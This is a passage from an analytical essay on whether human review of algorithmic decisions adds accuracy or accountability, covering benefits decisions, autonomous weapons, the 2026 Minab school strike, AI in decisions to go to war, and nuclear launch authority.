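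Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a headline. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that they acted on misleading information in a room that others had designed, at a plant whose managers had put off repairs.

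In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The company employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver failed to do her job, but Uber had chosen a design that relied on a person to watch for rare events, which people are bad at.

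Public authorities can also blame human reviewers for an algorithm's mistakes. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them, for "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they decided to use the system.

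Green also argues that human review makes flawed tools look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support to give jobseekers. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" for staff. Agencies can therefore credit the algorithm when things go well and blame the staff when they don't. Green finds a similar evasion in the *Loomis* case on risk scores in sentencing, where the court responded to its own concerns about the quality of the scores by pointing to judges' discretion. He argues that if the scores weren't good enough, the court should have kept them out of sentencing until they were.

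To judge roughly whether a reviewer is to blame, we could adapt Elish's idea and ask what the reviewer would have had to do to prevent the mistake. The official with 84 seconds per file would have had to ignore her other work or guess which letter to read. The manager who gave her 300 files could have prevented the mistake by giving her fewer.

### Justify the tool first

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, instead of relying on a reviewer to make it safe. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the tool is, as many campaigners say police facial recognition is. If the use could be acceptable, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous tests and on openness about its code and data. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly run by itself on decisions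 that need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

The agency would also have to test the reviewers. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, where mistakes do little harm, and then testing the officials who will use the tool. The agency would publish the results, get approval from the public or an elected body before introducing the system, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

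The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it would expose a department that had never checked whether its officials catch errors. But Green mostly sorts decisions by type. Disability claims with a published points table look like decisions that need little discretion, and his proposal would treat Hale's claim like the rest. His default also puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the software. If the software would wrongly refuse fewer people than the officials do, delaying it for months of experiments and hearings also harms people. That is a reason to test quickly, and perhaps to make departments justify the way they decide now.

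### Designs that could work better

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County did well partly because they had their own information. An agency could go further and have officials reach a provisional decision before they see the machine's decision. Some experiments have found that this improves people's use of advice, since they have to think about the case first. But in Everett's trial, clinicians who assessed the case before seeing the model's opinion did no better than those who saw the opinion first. Deciding first also saves no time, because the official still does the whole job.

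*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a variation in which an algorithm used a person's first prediction to decide whether to offer advice. People who received advice every time responded weakly to it and often failed to recognise when it was most useful. People paid more attention to the selective advice, which came more often when the algorithm was more accurate than they were. Those who saw the algorithm repeatedly also showed signs of imitating it, so an official's own first decision may become less independent over the years.

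#### Sending people the difficult cases

An agency can also reserve its staff's time for cases in which the algorithm's output is uncertain or the stakes are high. The best evidence comes from medicine. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, two radiologists read each scan for half the women, as is normal. For the other half, software sorted the scans by risk and sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with the software and 5.0 without it, and they did 44 per cent fewer readings. The software also marked suspicious areas on some scans, so the improvement can't be credited to the sorting alone.

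Every scan in that trial still went to at least one radiologist, and each scan contained the evidence the software needed. Hale's form looks ordinary, so a department using this method would also have to send an official every refusal where the claimant had attached a letter.

#### Appeals and sampling

Appeals rely on the people affected to identify mistakes, and those people often know things that the authority doesn't. In the United States, private insurers that provide Medicare cover refused about 3.4 million requests to approve treatment in 2022, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed about a tenth of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 83 per cent of those. People made some of the original decisions, so these figures don't measure the performance of algorithms alone. The appeals evidently corrected many refusals, but people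 with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't infer that 83 per cent of all refusals were wrong. Some of the refusals that nobody appealed were surely wrong too, and they weren't reviewed.

Sampling doesn't depend on anyone's energy or knowledge. A department can have experienced staff decide a random selection of claims from scratch and compare their decisions with the system's. Checking 20 claims a day at 20 minutes each takes roughly one full-time official, and after a few months the department will have a fair idea of how often the system goes wrong.

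Whether it then improves depends on what the department does with the results. For nearly fifteen years, lawyers at the American board that hears veterans' benefit appeals reviewed a random 5 per cent of draft decisions and sent judges a memo when they found a legal error. Daniel Ho and colleagues compared reviewed and unreviewed cases in "Quality Review of Mass Adjudication" (2019) and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often people appealed or won. The board used the same reviews to report its accuracy, so the reviewers had a reason to find few errors. They were checking human judges, but a department that wanted a good score for its new software would have the same reason.

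An agency could also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits department could slip refusals it knows to be wrong into the official's 300 files and count how many she catches. It should also add correct refusals with sad letters attached, or it would reward her for overturning everything. If she caught only one in ten of the wrong refusals, the department could no longer present her signature as a safeguard.

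### If review adds no accuracy

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that legislators often put a person into a system without deciding what that person should do, which they call a trap. Legislators list what people do well, such as adapting to an unusual case, and what machines do well, such as working fast and consistently. They expect a combination to have both sets of strengths, but it can just as easily have the person's slowness and the machine's inflexibility.

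"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles that a human reviewer might have. The reviewer might correct errors or bias, act as a fail-safe when the system breaks down, give reasons that justify the result, protect the dignity of the person affected, or take responsibility for the decision. The reviewer might also slow the process down, help people deal with the system, show that a human was involved, or be there simply to keep a person employed.

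Each of these roles needs a different arrangement. A person acting as a fail-safe has to be able to switch the system off and see patterns across thousands of files, but doesn't need to read Hale's. Someone protecting Hale's dignity probably has to talk to her. Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to regulate the whole system, including the training and the software's interface, instead of just adding a person to it.

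An official who doesn't improve accuracy might still be worth having. Suppose she spends twenty minutes on each claim and makes as many mistakes as she corrects, so that the department refuses forty deserving claimants in every thousand, as the software would alone. If Volokh is right that only the result matters, the department is wasting her salary. On Tasioulas's view, Hale gains something, because a person has considered Hale's reason for avoiding the drug, has adopted the decision as her own, and can change her mind if Hale shows her that it was wrong.

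A signature after 84 seconds provides none of this. The official would be answerable only in the sense that Hale could complain about her, which makes her a moral crumple zone. To answer for the decision properly, she needs time, information and the power to change it, as she would to catch errors, but she doesn't need to be better than the machine. A minister can't easily take her place. He can answer for buying the software and for giving officials too many files, but he couldn't tell Hale why her son's seizures didn't count.

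Review that makes decisions worse is harder to defend. If the official's changes raised wrongful refusals from forty to forty-five in every thousand, five more people would lose their benefit so that everyone could have a person to answer to them. The department could avoid this by letting her turn refusals into awards but not the reverse. She would still make mistakes, including paying some people who don't qualify, but she could not refuse anyone whom the machine would have paid.

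## Must people make decisions about the use of force?

Armed forces also promise that a person will review their software's recommendations, but an appeal cannot help someone killed by a mistaken strike. The use of force involves three different decisions. A government decides whether to go to war, which the United Nations Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. During a war, commanders decide whom and what to strike, under international humanitarian law. In nuclear-armed states, somebody decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, perhaps within minutes of a warning.

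An army may choose thousands of targets and can check some of its choices afterwards. Governments start wars much less often, and no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so a system that controlled nuclear launches would have no past cases to learn from. A good record in choosing targets would therefore be weak evidence that a machine could safely decide whether to go to war or launch nuclear weapons.

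Most of the debate concerns autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines them as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on but may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone isn't autonomous if its pilot selects the targets and decides when to attack. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI.

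### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, we could try him for a war crime. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if we can fairly hold somebody responsible for such deaths, and in this case he finds nobody. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they couldn't predict what an aircraft that learns from experience would do. The commander didn't choose the target. The aircraft can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

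One reply is that commanders already answer for weapons they don't steer. An artillery officer can't know exactly where each shell will land. If she knows some land two hundred metres off target, and there is a clinic that far away, we can blame her for taking the risk. Sparrow accepts this for artillery but thinks blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the choices. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who aren't fully under anyone's control or fully responsible for what they do.

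Sparrow's argument depends on a machine independent enough that its choices aren't the commander's but not enough of an agent to take the blame. Even then, an officer who launches a weapon she can't predict has made a reckless choice of her own. If the weapon is well tested and very rarely hits civilians, perhaps nobody deserves blame when it does, just as nobody may deserve blame when the brakes fail on a well-maintained lorry. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016) that what matters is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether somebody is responsible for every death. Sparrow's argument is therefore a better case against using unpredictable weapons than for requiring a person to choose each target.

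### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), they describe a racist who joins an army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. Something still seems wrong with what he does, and most of us would rather the army sent somebody else. From this, the three philosophers infer that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons. A machine can't act for reasons at all, so it can't meet this standard.

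Soldiers often fail to act for the right reasons too. Many fight out of fear or loyalty to their friends, or because the state conscripted them. Purves and his co-authors can accept this, because they treat the lack of right reasons as one consideration among several. Their objection doesn't amount to an absolute ban, since they allow that an autonomous weapon might follow moral requirements so much better than soldiers do that we should use it anyway.

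The comparison with the racist is also imperfect, because he has bad reasons and the machine has none. A bullet has no reasons either, so we ask why someone fired it, and we could similarly ask why the commander launched the autonomous weapon. Purves and his co-authors would say that the weapon, unlike a bullet, makes a further decision about whom to kill. Whether it really decides anything is part of the earlier dispute about machine judgment.

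The argument from dignity is about the person who is killed. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine which decides to kill people treats them as mere targets. They can't appeal to its humanity, and nobody considers at that moment whether they should live. George Orwell described seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could have shot him but didn't, because a man in that state was visibly "a fellow creature". The laws of war would have allowed the shot, so this was mercy, and the soldier probably never knew.

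The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons are a special threat to dignity. A person killed in an artillery barrage gets no individual consideration either, and it's hard to see why that death is more dignified. This is a good reply when the machine replaces a gun thirty kilometres away, but a much weaker one when it replaces a person close enough to see the target as an individual. The dignity argument also hardly applies to a weapon that only shoots down missiles, which may be why many proposals single out weapons that target people.

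### Can a machine weigh civilian lives?

The rule of proportionality in international humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. Many critics of autonomous weapons say that nobody can compute whether harm is excessive in this sense.

Part of it can be computed. Suppose a missile launcher stands beside a house, and there is a 30 per cent chance that ten people are inside and would die in an attack. The expected number of deaths is

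0.3 × 10 = 3

But we can't tell from this whether destroying the launcher is worth three lives, and the law has no common unit for comparing them. In 2000, a committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the two differently.

People can still set a limit on expected civilian deaths and have a machine apply it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders reportedly needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike that they expected to kill about thirty or more civilians. But the military advantage of a strike can change while the limit stays fixed. A missile launcher that is very important at noon may be worthless as a target by three, because its crew has run out of missiles or the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. A weapon launched at noon would have to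 take this into account. A human pilot would too, but she could understand why a ceasefire mattered even if nobody had briefed her on it.

In "Prediction and Judgment" (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. Goldfarb is one of the economists who use "judgment" for working out how good or bad each outcome would be. When prediction becomes cheaper, the things that armies need alongside it, namely good data and judgment, become more valuable. Software that finds five hundred possible targets a day leaves somebody with five hundred questions about whether to attack them. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks roughly like this:

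| | Clear judgment | Difficult judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automate the task | Combine people and machines |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | Leave it to people |

Routine logistics often has clear goals and good data, while strategy usually has unclear goals and poor data. Automation is dangerous when the goals are clear but the data are misleading, because clear goals make it tempting to automate anyway. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack whatever AI depends on, for example by feeding it false data, so they predict a lot of uncertainty and friction rather than quick wars between robots.

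This account of what armies need is persuasive, but an army may not meet those needs. A government could use cheap prediction to attack more targets with the same number of officers, just as a benefits department could give its caseworkers more claims. A general could also exercise judgment, in the economists' sense, in advance rather than case by case, by deciding how much each kind of target is worth.

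### Judgment before the approval

A person may approve every strike and still have little influence on which targets an army hits. Davidovic (2026) explains in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* how this could happen with agents built on language models. "Kill chain" is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An early step, data fusion, combines drone video, radar, intercepted calls and written reports into a single picture.

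Suppose a commander believes a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks an AI agent to find out which. The agent divides the task into steps, sends a drone for another look, and compares the results. Three cameras have picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, so the agent names a truck. It has decided which sensors to trust, what to leave out, and whether the evidence is good enough to stop without asking a person. Its record of earlier searches may have affected all of these decisions. In older systems, engineers had to specify most of them in advance.

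The commander still decides what to do about the truck, but she sees only the evidence the agent selected. Davidovic compares her to a prosecutor who hears from a police officer that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the type of gun used, but not that a video proves the suspect was somewhere else. If the prosecutor charges an innocent man, the main explanation is what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic argues that human judgment must be at least an important part of the explanation for why an army struck one target and not another. She concludes that language-model agents shouldn't do data fusion for lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions.

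However, the police officer in Davidovic's example is human, so the example shows that whoever selects the evidence has great power over the decision, but not that a person must select it. Human analysts have always filtered information for commanders. To show that the machine is worse, Davidovic needs a further argument, for example that a commander can question analysts about what they left out and hold them responsible for it. She also thinks people couldn't oversee such agents in real time without relying on more AI. That may be true for a thousand targets, but an officer could still ask to see the original images of one building.

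Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using agents this way. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon explicitly plans to develop them for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She considers a ban unrealistic and suggests better testing, some safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. She warns that a final human signature could distract governments from these measures.

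### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ. The Pentagon had still not published its own report in mid-October, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what we know about the role of AI therefore comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

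The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database. As with Ruth Hale's reason for avoiding her medication, the decisive fact was missing from the record the system used.

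The old classification went into the Maven Smart System, software made by the company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and uses AI to help plan operations. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven did much of the work in minutes. The officials told Bloomberg that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

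The officials also blamed haste and staff cuts. American forces hit more than a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams were working at once and had prepared their target lists beforehand. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian protection units. His cuts reduced the team at the command that carried out the strike from ten people to one, and nobody from any civilian protection team reviewed the school.

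The reports support the claim that overreliance on AI was one of several causes of the school strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that they don't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people keep the final authority over targets. Before Bloomberg's investigation appeared, Marijan wrote in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that outdated intelligence was probably responsible, not AI itself. We don't know whether the school would have survived if the planners had worked without Maven, because the false classification was much older than the war plan.

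In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had known of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the American government rejected the findings.

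A court could hold many people responsible for the Minab strike, so it isn't an example of Sparrow's problem. It is closer to what Goldfarb and Lindsay call premature automation, since the planners knew what they wanted to destroy but had bad data. It also partly fits Davidovic's argument, because the people who approved the strike depended on information that others had assembled. But people made the crucial mistakes in that information, years earlier. Palantir has since added a feature that checks intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. If it works, more automation could prevent some mistakes of this kind.

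### The rules on weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. It does not require a person to approve each target. The United States says the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone could approve each shot. But the word "appropriate" gives commanders little guidance on how much judgment they must exercise.

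Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. The negotiators' December 2025 draft, which Davidovic quotes, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that these weapons comply with international law. Humanitarian law already applies to them, but governments disagree about whether to add specific rules and whether those should be binding.

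The treaty's review conference in November 2026 didn't settle this. About a hundred countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and to recommend later whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

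The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. This fits the moral arguments fairly well, because the worry about responsibility is greatest for unpredictable weapons and the worry about dignity arises only when a weapon targets people. But such a treaty wouldn't have applied to the Minab strike if people made the final decision, as Cooper says they do.

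### Whether to go to war

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that governments and scholars have concentrated on weapons and neglected the use of AI in decisions to start wars. It describes two ways AI could be involved in these decisions. An automated defence might begin a war by itself, perhaps by responding to a cyber attack. In a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, an autonomous underwater vehicle can't recognise a warning shot as a warning, which helps to turn an encounter into a war. Alternatively, a cabinet might make the decision itself after software predicts that a neighbour is likely to attack.

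Some researchers expect AI to change decisions about going to war in four ways. It may displace human judgment, which deterrence relies on because each side assumes the other's leaders fear war and may be looking for a way out. Leaders may defer to software because of automation bias and lose their own skill at making these decisions. A government may be unable to explain why it went to war if it relied on a system that nobody understands. And institutions may change as they come to depend on these systems, perhaps becoming less responsive to criticism from other countries.

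The third problem is also practical. Sarah Logan, writing in the same collection, notes that investigators can hold leaders to account for unjust wars partly because officials keep records of their deliberations. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq depended on such records. If the crucial step in the decision is a model's forecast, the minutes may record only that ministers accepted it.

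Karina Vold, another contributor to the collection, is less worried. She suggests that software could help tired commanders by narrowing their options and making the possible consequences easier to picture. People can also start a war on bad intelligence without AI, as the invasion of Iraq showed. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI "imminent and inevitable" but concede that their proposal is still speculative, so there is very little evidence about whether such a role would make these decisions better or worse.

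Such evidence would be hard to get, because forecasts of war have the same problem as forecasts about bail. If a government attacks first because software predicts an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have happened. The software could be wrong repeatedly and still appear to have prevented several wars. A forecast is also a weak legal basis for an attack, since the Charter's right of self-defence concerns what a particular state does, not what states in similar situations have usually done. Even with an accurate system, ministers would therefore still have to make most of the decision, including whether the war would be lawful and what would be worth fighting for.

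Hardly any international rules address the use of AI in deciding whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller think it escapes attention because the software looks harmless compared with a weapon, and because governments deliberate about war in secret and don't want outsiders to restrict them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 61 states supported a non-binding document that does mention the risks of escalation and a lower threshold for conflict.

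### Nuclear launch

There is more agreement about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. These are political statements, and one country would find it hard to verify what another has programmed its systems to do.

Later steps have been modest. In December 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, without the support of the United States or Russia.

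One argument for automating retaliation is that an enemy would have less reason to attack a country whose missiles would launch even after its leaders had been killed. Erskine and Miller accept that this could strengthen deterrence in principle, but find very little interest anywhere in handing the whole decision to machines.

One reason for caution is that attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. Suppose also that a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. Over a million days, we would expect one real attack and ten false alarms, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false. A machine that launched at every alarm, even from a system this accurate, would probably start a nuclear war by mistake.

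In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were coming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles and that ground radar had detected nothing, though he admitted he hadn't been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken reflected sunlight for launches. People often cite the story as an argument for human judgment, but another officer might have reported an attack, and a program that required confirmation from radar would also have waited.

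The case for leaving launch decisions to people is that nobody can test an automated launch system on real cases or correct its first serious mistake. A person might also hesitate when a machine would not, which is valuable when most alarms are false. This argument doesn't require people to be especially wise. It concerns how well people and machines perform, but it is hard to see what evidence could overturn it.

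A person who decides whether to launch nuclear weapons may still depend on AI for information. In the United States, the president alone can order their use, and he would rely on some of the country's 18 intelligence organisations. Erskine and Miller point out that several of these may use their own AI systems, so he could receive conflicting assessments in a crisis without being able to examine any of them. In its 2024 planning guidance, the United States committed to having a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" his decision. Taken literally, "informing" would also cover the people who prepare the intelligence, whereas the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself.
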